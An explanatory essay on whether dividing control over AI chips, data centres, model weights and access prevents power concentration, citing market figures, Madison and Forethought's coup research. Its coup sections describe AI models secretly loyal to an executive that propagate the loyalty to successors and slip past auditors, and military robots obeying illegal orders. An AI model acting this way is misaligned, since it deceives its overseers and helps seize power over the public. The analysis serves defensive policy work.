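# Dividing authority over AI compute and models: when it prevents concentration of power and when it helps entrenched rulers

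## The chips, models and decisions that can be divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips in large data centres. A small number of companies supply those chips, own the data centres and train the most capable models. A person or group with sole control of these resources might use them to seize or keep power, and one proposed safeguard is to divide control among several companies, agencies, branches of government or countries. Research on autocracies gives a reason to doubt this safeguard, because rulers with ample resources often gain when their potential opponents cannot act together. Both claims can be true because "dividing control" covers very different arrangements, and their effects depend largely on which resource is divided and among whom.

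Power is concentrated when very few people can make decisions that bind everyone else, and nobody can stop or remove them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs divide the extreme form into three parts: AI helps an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Figures on who holds the chips are relevant only to the first part. A company can dominate a market for decades without ruling anyone. A government could combine even a modest stock of chips with the police force it already commands.

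### From chip design to the user

"Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei design most of the rest. A designer chooses which customers to supply and in what order, and its government can forbid some sales.

The United States has forbidden some chip sales to China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 of its H800 chips, a version it made for China, in the third quarter of 2023. Washington tightened its export rules that October, and sales fell to about 20,000 in the fourth quarter. From early 2024 a different chip, the H20, replaced the H800. By Epoch's measure, the H800 equals the H100, Nvidia's standard chip at the time, while the H20 has about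 15 percent of the H100's computing power, so trade continued with a much weaker product. Refusing to sell chips to a buyer also quickly reduces its share of the world's computing capacity, because the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A company that had a tenth of that capacity and received no new chips for a year would end the year with about 3 percent.

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on whether one measures computing power or value. Its chips account for over 60 percent of total computing power in Epoch's data from January 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put the figure at about three-fifths in November. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Prices may account for much of the gap. When a company designs chips for its own use, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*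 values them at what the company pays its suppliers. It therefore lists Google's TPU v6e at about $4,000 and Nvidia's H100 at $25,000, although the TPU's rated computing power is more than 90 percent of the H100's. The share of computing power is the better guide to who can run powerful AI. That share may be shifting. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, Google's supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

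Neither Nvidia nor Google makes its own chips. For the most advanced ones, both rely mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry (a firm that manufactures chips to other companies' designs). Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66 percent two years earlier, with Samsung second at 6 percent. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including phone chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Stead and Hobbs put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90 percent.

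TSMC can refuse buyers because its advanced manufacturing capacity is scarce. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity on two of its advanced generations of chip manufacturing, so more chips for one buyer meant a longer wait for another. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but that does not mean they can supply them in volume. Counterpoint Research still names Samsung's yield, the fraction of its chips that work, as the key to winning advanced orders.

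Most finished chips go to a few large technology companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Stead and Hobbs state that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate, because it would leave Meta and Oracle with at most about 4 percent between them. Epoch has published the method behind its figure.

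A data centre's owner decides who may rent its machines, how many and on what terms. The government of the country where the data centre stands can overrule the owner, so control over computing power can be concentrated by country as well as by owner. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

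Training turns compute into a model. The developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly use machines that belong to somebody else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used in December 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.62 million. These estimates have wide ranges, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind.

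Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents compute chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a direct competitor of its own laboratory. SpaceXAI does too, since Epoch AI lists it as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as the user. A supplier that withdrew its machines could halt a developer's work until the developer found others. Other machines exist because the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI expects that their share may grow a good deal within a few years.

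Training a model produces a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a developer that keeps the weights private can deny the model to everyone else. A developer that publishes them gives up that power permanently, because it cannot recall the copies. These "open-weight" models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on Epoch's general index of capability, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cyber capabilities, which matter more to anyone planning to seize a government's systems, *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months in October. Keeping weights private therefore gives a developer a lead of several months over the public. The real lead is probably longer, because companies use some models they have not released, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours observes in *Extreme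 power concentration*.

The last item is model access, the ability to use a model through a company's service, from inside the company, or by holding the weights. A provider can close an account, cap its use or keep the strongest model for its own staff. Large cloud companies, as well as the developers themselves, sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over the machines a cloud company uses for this purpose, and so be unable to simply move them to its own research.

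### Development, service and use

People who disagree about whether AI is "concentrated" are often talking about different links in this chain. Development is concentrated when few organisations can train frontier models. Service provision is concentrated when few organisations run the models for everyone else. Control over use is a separate matter of who decides which tasks the models perform, whose instructions they follow and what extra training adapts them to a particular job.

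Control over developing, hosting and using AI models can be concentrated to different degrees. If one developer published its weights and a hundred firms ran copies, a single company would control development but many would provide the service. If a hundred developers all rented from one cloud company, that company would control hosting while development stayed divided. At present a handful of companies develop frontier models and a handful of large firms host them, while OpenAI alone has around a billion users who apply its models to their own purposes. Within development, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that compute, data and skills are strongly concentrated, but that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities.

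Whoever owns the hardware and the weights can cut users off, so the users' share may not count as control at all. In ordinary times, a cloud company lets its customers run nearly anything they like, and cutting them off would lose it their fees and could breach its contracts. But someone about to take control of a state would have little reason to worry about lost revenue or a suit for breach of contract. Widespread use therefore shows that power is dispersed today, but gives only limited assurance that the owners could not take it back.

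### Joint control, separate holdings and divided oversight

Under joint control, a single system works only when several parties approve. For example, a frontier model's weights might unlock only after both the developer and a court have entered a key. Under separate holdings, several parties each have sole control of a system of similar strength, roughly as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do now. Divided oversight splits the job of supervising the systems without changing who controls them. In the United States, for instance, the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, while the Federal Trade Commission polices competition among the firms that buy them.

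Writers on the subject use "fragmentation" for all of these arrangements, but they work differently when one party turns bad. Under joint control, that party can block the system but cannot use it if the other key-holders refuse. Under separate holdings, it has a complete system, and the only check is that other parties have systems too. Under divided oversight, the harm depends on which supervisor has failed and whether any other supervisor may act in its area.

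Adding a party also has different effects in each arrangement. Another key-holder makes misuse harder but also slows legitimate use, because one more person can refuse. Another holder of a complete system reduces the lead of the existing holders, but it is also one more organisation that might misuse the system or let thieves copy it. Another supervisor may notice problems that the others miss, or it may take authority from an agency that was strong enough to act only while it held all of it. An argument for one of these arrangements therefore lends little support to the others.

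### Counting holders by size

A plain count of companies is a poor measure of division, because it treats a giant and a start-up alike. The effective number weights each holder by its size. Write each holder's share as a fraction *s*, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the total:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

If three holders have 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares of their shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number of holders is 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Three equal holders would give exactly 3, so the uneven split lowers the number by about 0.4. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties.

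If one holder has 80 percent and twenty others have 1 percent each, the squares sum to 0.64 + 20 × 0.0001 = 0.642, and the effective number is about 1.6. This low number correctly reflects one holder's dominance. Among the twenty rivals alone, each has a 5 percent share, the squares sum to 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, and the effective number is 20. A single figure for the whole system therefore does not show that the dominant holder's rivals are highly fragmented.

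The single figure can even be misleading. If the twenty small holders merged into one with 20 percent, the dominant holder would face a sizable opponent for the first time. Yet the effective number for the whole would fall from about 1.56 to 1.47, as though control had become more concentrated. Assessing whether rivals could resist the dominant holder requires two numbers, its share and the effective number of the other holders.

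Advanced manufacturing is lopsided in this way. On Counterpoint Research's figures for the third quarter of 2026, the effective number of foundries is about 1.7. Without TSMC it is at least 4.6, even counting all the small foundries as one firm. Frontier development is more evenly divided. Among the five developers in Epoch's estimates for December 2025, the effective number is about 4.5, close to the maximum of five.

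The figure of 4.5 overstates the holders' independence, because the formula treats each holder as fully independent and two of the five rent nearly all their machines. The formula also doesn't distinguish between forms of division. It gives a count of 3 whether three parties must all approve an action or each own a complete system.

Most of the debate over who should control compute and frontier models falls into three positions. The first is that control should be divided, so that no person or small group can use AI to seize power alone. The second is that a single, publicly accountable authority should have control, because dividing it leaves developers racing one another and nobody responsible for the outcome. The third is that division may help a ruler, who keeps the strongest systems while rivals and overseers are too scattered to act together.

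## The case for dividing control so that no one can seize power

James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, made the classic case for dividing power in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging the states to ratify it. In Federalist 47, from early 1788, he defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, whether those hands belonged to one person or many, and whether or not voters had chosen them. He accepted that the branches could take some part in each other's work, as long as nobody who held the whole of one power also held the whole of another.

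In *Federalist 51*, published that February, Madison argued that to keep the branches apart, the officials of each needed both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and the defence had to match the danger of attack. A judge whose salary depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. For the same reason, according to Teaching American History's summary, *Federalist No. 51*, one branch should not appoint the members of another except in specific cases.

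Madison wanted to balance the powers of government. He expected the legislature to dominate any republic, so in *Federalist 51* he proposed splitting it into separate chambers. He thought the executive, which was weaker, might need strengthening. He also relied on the state and federal governments to control each other.

Madison used the word "divide" differently in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter dated 24 October 1787, where the danger comes from majorities. Every civilised society, he wrote, contains rich and poor, creditors and debtors, landowners, merchants and manufacturers, along with rival religions and parties. He argued that a majority that shares an interest will oppress everyone else, and that neither prudence nor concern for reputation nor religion would restrain it. He proposed a republic so large and varied that a majority could not easily unite around an unjust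 aim. He therefore held that *divide et impera* (divide and rule), "the reprobated axiom of tyranny", was, under certain qualifications, the only policy by which a republic could govern justly.

Madison's main qualification was about size. He warned that in too large a republic, "a defensive concert may be rendered too difficult" when the people in office became the oppressors. Citizens had to be divided enough to protect minorities from a majority, but still able to combine against their government. Dividing the offices was meant to protect the whole public from its officials. A ruler who wanted to stay in power would instead prefer to unite the offices under one person and keep citizens from combining.

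Madison's argument supports dividing control among the people who could use AI to dominate everyone else, but not dividing the courts, legislators and citizens who would have to stop them.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Madison could assume that any ruler needed the help of thousands of people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers may stop needing that help.

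Even a dictator depends on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so someone planning a coup cannot count on a following.

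Hadshar made the point more broadly in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all require many willing people, so a leader is limited by what people will agree to do. Labour is also an unusual form of bargaining power because nobody can confiscate a worker's ability to work, not even a government that locks the worker up.

AI could do the work that rulers now need people to do. The argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2025. They would surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and could also control robots. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working day and night. Someone seizing power with enough of these systems would not need to win over soldiers or officials.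 Strikes would be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' work. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

AI would also let people turn money into power more directly. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find, persuade and organise people with the right skills, and beyond a certain size an organisation stops gaining from new staff. Hadshar expects AI to remove most of these limits, because an AI's owner can buy more computing power and run more copies of it.

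Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a related danger in which no one has to plot to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed humans to take part, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces people. Dividing control would do little to prevent this. Ten competing companies could each replace their workers, and competition would push them to do so, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure are eventually replaced by those who don't. The case for dividing control is strongest when the danger is a few people deliberately seizing power.

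### How AI could enable a coup

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make it easier to seize power. The first is that AI systems openly obey the leader of an institution. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to deploy systems that follow the law, and outsiders will examine those systems closely.

Suppose an army replaces some of its soldiers with robots during an international crisis. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out illegal orders in some situations. More careful designers would still face a hard problem, because the authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. The robots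 would not have to make up the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

The second condition is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve one institution while working for somebody outside it. Executives at a leading AI company are best placed to create one. An executive could order the company's AI to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could do the same to its successor. Eventually one of these models might pass the army's security tests and end up controlling its weapons.

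In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be hard for anyone to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model, because doing so took a lot of technical work that others would probably notice. Once AI does that work, there may be no colleagues left to notice it. Outside auditors might also miss the loyalty if the company they inspect has much better AI than they do.

The third condition is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, which could be enough to seize power even if no army had deployed any AI. A small group might hack into military systems, or design and build weapons in secret. It might also use AI advice on law, propaganda and alliances to remove the checks on an elected leader one at a time. Access could narrow because fewer companies can afford to compete, or because one pulls ahead once AI speeds up AI research. It could also narrow inside a company, since managers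 will probably restrict the most dangerous capabilities, and the researchers who now need frontier models for their work may lose their jobs to those models. A chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why even a small lead might be dangerous. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of the same few months could become a vast difference in capability. Such a gap would matter because defenders increasingly need AI too. By June 2026, when Cotra wrote, AI could find a huge range of flaws in important software, and developers had to use AI to repair them fast enough. If one company's AI became far better than the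 rest, the police and the army might have only that company's AI to protect them from it.

Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on how fast AI research will accelerate, which is uncertain. With slower progress, competitors and governments would have more time to catch up. The danger from AI that openly obeys a head of state does not depend on fast acceleration, because it requires only capable systems and a badly designed chain of command.

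### Why one holder is worse than several

If everyone has a dangerous capability, terrorists and hostile states have it too, but a single person or group with sole access may use it to take power. Forethought argues that giving access to a limited group of independent and trusted parties keeps both risks lower, and strongly recommends against giving it to a single actor. Denying access to everyone works only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because anyone who did would be the only one with the capability.

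Dividing control among several AI projects helps partly because they can check each other's models for secret loyalties. Such checks take expertise close to that of the model's developer. If one project were far ahead, only that project could check its models properly, and the AI systems it used might share the secret loyalty. Several projects of similar strength could check one another's models, and in the most sensitive settings their AI systems could monitor each other at work.

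Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models, whereas a sole project could keep its best models to itself without losing market share. If a government bought all its AI from one supplier, a single hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every system it used, including its weapons.

These are good reasons to prefer several holders to one, but they do not show that the other holders could stop a coup in progress. A company with an excellent model and no troops might expose a rival's plot or defend computers against it, but could do little about armed robots already surrounding a parliament. Forethought accepts that company executives or officials could seize power even where several companies have similar capabilities. It also grants that a single project could reduce other dangers, such as those from a race between developers. It concludes that governments should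 avoid centralising development unless centralising is necessary to reduce those other dangers.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that restricting access in the name of safety lets a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may pursue. This drawback of concentration arises long before any coup, even if every one of those companies is well run. He agrees that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and his argument does not settle how widely to share the most dangerous capabilities.

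### Dividing decisions, weapons and access

Forethought's report recommends that developers train their models to obey the law, refuse to help with coups and refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. But whoever controls the training can change what the models learn, so the report also recommends giving several parties the information and authority to intervene.

Within a company, dividing control means having a strong, independent board and employees who keep some influence over development even when AI could replace them. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review the code. Using a model without its safety restrictions could require several people's permission. The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies of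 the fingerprint in several safe places so that anyone with a copy could later check for tampering. These measures have to bind the most senior executives, because they are the most likely to demand an exception.

Forethought recommends avoiding unnecessary centralisation among companies and encouraging "vertical disintegration", in which separate firms handle successive stages of production. A company that designed its own chips, owned its own data centres and trained its own models would depend on fewer outsiders than one that had to buy from others.

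Contracts between companies and governments could give each side a veto over particularly dangerous projects. Forethought finds this option especially promising because contracts are relatively easy to put in place and would address a significant part of the risk. Regulators could also require a company to seek approval before certain developments.

Countries could divide control through a formal agreement modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. They could also divide it informally, by supporting AI development and chip production in more than one country.

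This programme creates joint control through mutual vetoes, keeps holdings separate by supporting several developers, and divides oversight among auditors and legislative committees.

The most specific proposals concern the military. They call for armies to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier cannot take over the whole force. But if those suppliers all designed their weapons with one company's AI model, they could all pass on the same secret loyalty, so Forethought also wants the suppliers' AI to come from several projects.

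Command over the weapons needs to be divided too. One way is to put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general who wants to use many must go through human subordinates. Another is to require several people to approve any order for a large group of weapons to act together, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI behaving as intended. Dictators also divide their armed forces to protect themselves from coups, so these arrangements protect the public only if the head of state cannot control all the parts.

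For access to AI models, Forethought recommends different rules for different capabilities.

| Capability | Who should have it | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | Neither a company nor a small group of officials should develop weapons unsupervised |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the military; others later | Several parties monitor the work, in case someone exploits a flaw instead of repairing it |
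| AI research | Employees and auditors | Nobody should be able to create secret loyalties that others cannot detect |
| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | No single actor should gain an overwhelming advantage |

Cotra proposes a simpler rule that if a company uses a model internally, it must let anyone buy access to it. She would also require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and would have a third party check compliance with both rules. The first rule would spread access even when one developer is far ahead. She thinks it is hard to keep several companies level and that a tighter race would leave them less time for safety work.

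The rule is hard to reconcile with the table, though, because it would put an internal model that excels at designing weapons or breaking into computers on general sale. Access to the same model also does not give people equal power. Hadshar expects the rich to run far more copies than anyone else, and the seller would still hold the weights.

Legislatures and courts may have the strongest claim to better access to AI. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, reports that one remedy Hadshar favours is ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI systems. This resembles Madison's requirement that officials have the means to resist encroachment. A legislature that reviewed the president's AI-written plans with much weaker AI, or none, could legally object but might not understand what it was approving.

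### How likely a takeover is, and who might attempt it

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a 26 November post for Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong forum user nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both assumptions are true would put this danger at 11 or 12 percent, and would have to assess separately what happens if either is false.

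These numbers are the judgements of one person, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model makes the reasoning easier to follow and dispute, but its results are still guesses. Nobody can check the total against past cases, because there are none. The relative sizes of the routes to power are more useful than the total, because readers can dispute the reasons behind them.

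Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this lower share is that the company's own government can notice the company's growing power and end it.

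If that is right, the division of power between government and company already provides much of the protection against a company seizing power. The government commands the police and the army, the company has the models, and neither can easily take over without the other. An alliance between the two would remove this protection. Only other bodies could then stop them, such as the legislature, the courts, rival companies or the parts of the army that refused to go along. A mutual veto in their contract would be useless, since both would want the same thing.

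Dividing control inside a democracy would do nothing directly about an autocracy that overtakes it, and could make that more likely if it slowed the democracy down. The estimates therefore only partly support the first position. They suggest that limits on what a head of government can do with AI matter more than the number of AI companies, though that number also affects how easily a leader could find a willing partner.

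### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Anyone who could take over a country could presumably also dismiss a board, cancel an audit or rewrite the rules an AI model follows. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to a coup, but gives several reasons to think they would still help.

Some safeguards are beyond any one person's control. For example, a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and a company cannot abolish government oversight. If a leader tried to end transparency or shared decision-making, other powerful people would have a reason to resist because they would lose influence, and a coalition of them might succeed. Well-designed safeguards that impose little burden are harder to remove, because a leader cannot plausibly blame them for slowing the work. Many potential plotters may also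 be opportunists who would take an easy chance to seize power but would not spend years creating one. Finally, while people do not yet know who will be in a position to seize power, they all have an interest in preventing anyone from doing so.

The point about opportunists is the most persuasive because it holds even if safeguards can be broken. An executive who would have to corrupt several teams, mislead an auditor and alter fingerprints in several places may never try. Forethought suggests that this could prevent most attempts, and although it gives no evidence for that proportion, the mechanism is plausible. Trying to remove a safeguard can also alert others. For example, a president who tried to repeal a rule against sole command of military robots would alarm everyone who had supported it.

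The appeal to a shared interest is weaker because the heads of the leading AI companies and of their host governments already know that they are among the few people who could seize power. They may still support limits, out of principle or fear of one another. The appeal is most useful early, while nobody has a decisive lead.

A safeguard is also easier for a head of government to remove than for a company's chief executive, who would have to defeat a government. A head of government could change the law, threaten to cancel contracts, switch to a more obedient supplier or appoint loyalists to the agencies that hold a veto. The coalition that is supposed to resist would then have to act together against the person with the most power to reward and punish its members, which is the difficulty Madison raised with Jefferson.

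Forethought's reply therefore works well against company leaders and opportunists, but much less well against determined heads of government, who are involved in most of the risk that nonplus estimates. Against such a leader, a safeguard is valuable only if it gives real power to people the leader cannot dismiss, such as judges with secure tenure or legislators from other parties who have their own access to frontier models.

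## The case for one accountable authority

Some people who fear concentrated power think that dividing control over AI would make matters worse, because competing developers have reasons to neglect safety and voters cannot dismiss any of them. They propose a single authority that answers to the public. It might build the most advanced AI itself, or it might set common rules for the companies that build it. A single builder would hold far more power than a single rule-maker, so the case for common rules does not by itself justify a single builder.

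### Racing, theft and weak regulators

A company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued in November 2026 that a laboratory holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, and said that its own pause in training its most capable models had hurt it competitively. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, yet each has a reason to keep going while the others do. OpenAI wants shared limits, but does not conclude that developers should merge. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

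Division may also make theft easier. Each developer has its own staff, buildings and networks, and a thief who wants a frontier model needs to breach only one developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At the time, no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, let alone the levels that would stop a powerful state.

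Dangerous capabilities can spread without theft too. If ten developers can each build a model that helps design a biological weapon, the public's safety depends on the most careless of the ten. This matters most where attack is easier than defence, because the careful developers then cannot undo the damage.

Governments compete with each other, as companies do. A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a government that demands strict testing may lose data centres to one that doesn't. The laxer country then gains the investment from a risk that everyone shares. Belfield expects pressure on governments to harmonise their standards, close loopholes and stop this free-riding. A developer's threat to leave is probably less credible in frontier AI than in most industries, because it needs enormous data centres and chips that very few firms can supply.

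The last argument is about who answers for the outcome. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in November 2026 that power is moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (allAfrica, 2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants governments to take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes much further, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Adam Thierer replies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or public ownership. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

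### One Western project or several

Shortly before Donald Trump's second term began, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also worked on Forethought's coup report, asked in a post on the forum LessWrong whether the West should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single project. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The West could create a single project by merging the existing ones or by closing all but the leader. Both routes would need heavy involvement from the US government and could amount to nationalisation.

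A single project would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps less than it seems. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Centralising American AI development could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American computing power might reduce the pressure to race by lengthening the American lead, since a country with a large lead can pause and still stay ahead. But China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. The American project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if Washington had justified it as a way to beat China, a president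 would find it politically hard to pause when a pause was most useful.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones together. Davidson and Hadshar think centralising is more likely to keep models from minor thieves than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying. They expect the US government could secure several projects or force them to secure themselves. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that overall security would be only as good as the weakest project's.

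Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would increase the concentration of power. It would command more resources than any single competitor does now. As the coup report also argues, it would have no rivals to expose its misconduct or push it to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Good design could limit these effects, but a monopoly would share its models only if its leaders chose to, and they could later change their minds.

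Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because concentrated power is dangerous, but they call this very uncertain and warn readers not to be confident that centralising would be good. They would change their minds if a single project were the only kind that could be made secure, if regulation could not restrain Western companies, if China could not speed up in response, or if somebody designed a single project that reliably shared its services and resisted coups.

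The case for a single authority also depends heavily on how likely AI systems are to escape human control altogether. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is much higher has more reason to accept a monopoly to gain time. One commenter took roughly this view, disliking the idea of control by a defence department or a company but preferring control by almost any human group to no human control.

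Another commenter, John Wentworth, thought centralisation would slow progress massively. One author conceded that slower progress could help by leaving more time for safety research, but did not want a bureaucracy that made everyone less competent. The precedents are hard to interpret. One commenter said fusion research had slowed to a crawl after it centralised in the twentieth century, while another attributed the slowdown to a lack of suitable materials and electronics.

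Some people favour designing a good single project now because they think centralisation is inevitable. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it is. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, the market has room for at least two. Competition law also works against monopoly, and a government can get involved through contracts and partnerships without centralising development. They also conclude that how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

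### One project to train, many firms to sell

One compromise would centralise only part of the work. A single project would do the pre-training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and test the result for catastrophic risks. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them to particular tasks (post-training), build products and sell access.

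The law would bar the project from all other activities, so it could not sell to the public, charge monopoly prices, or spend its profits on lobbying and advertising. More than five firms might compete to serve customers, so the public would keep most of the benefits of competition. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, which would end the Western race in pre-training.

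The plan has two weak points. The companies could still race in post-training, which can add substantial capability. The project would also do some post-training of its own, including training AI agents that do AI research. It would therefore be the first to use the systems most likely to give it a decisive lead, and its staff could secretly break the ban on other activities. Besides the ban, the plan needs inspectors who understand those systems.

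Davidson and Hadshar suggest two alternatives that keep several developers. Under the first, all of them would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Under the second, a developer that had pulled ahead would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. Under either, other developers could continue if the leader failed or misbehaved.

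### An inspectorate, an alliance or a joint project

The least centralised of the international proposals would leave AI development where it is and inspect it. It is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor whether countries enforce common safeguards. National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, reports on how data centres use their chips, and independent tests before release. The agency would check the regulators and could later audit data centres itself.

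Belfield would enforce this through the chip supply. Under an accompanying treaty, a country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The plan assumes that progress will continue to require enormous training runs. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, would weaken the plan.

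Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers such an agency unlikely because the spread of AI is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies in general are leading AI policy astray. The chip figures address only part of Kozyulin's objection, because inspectors can find a large data centre but nobody can recall model weights that have already leaked.

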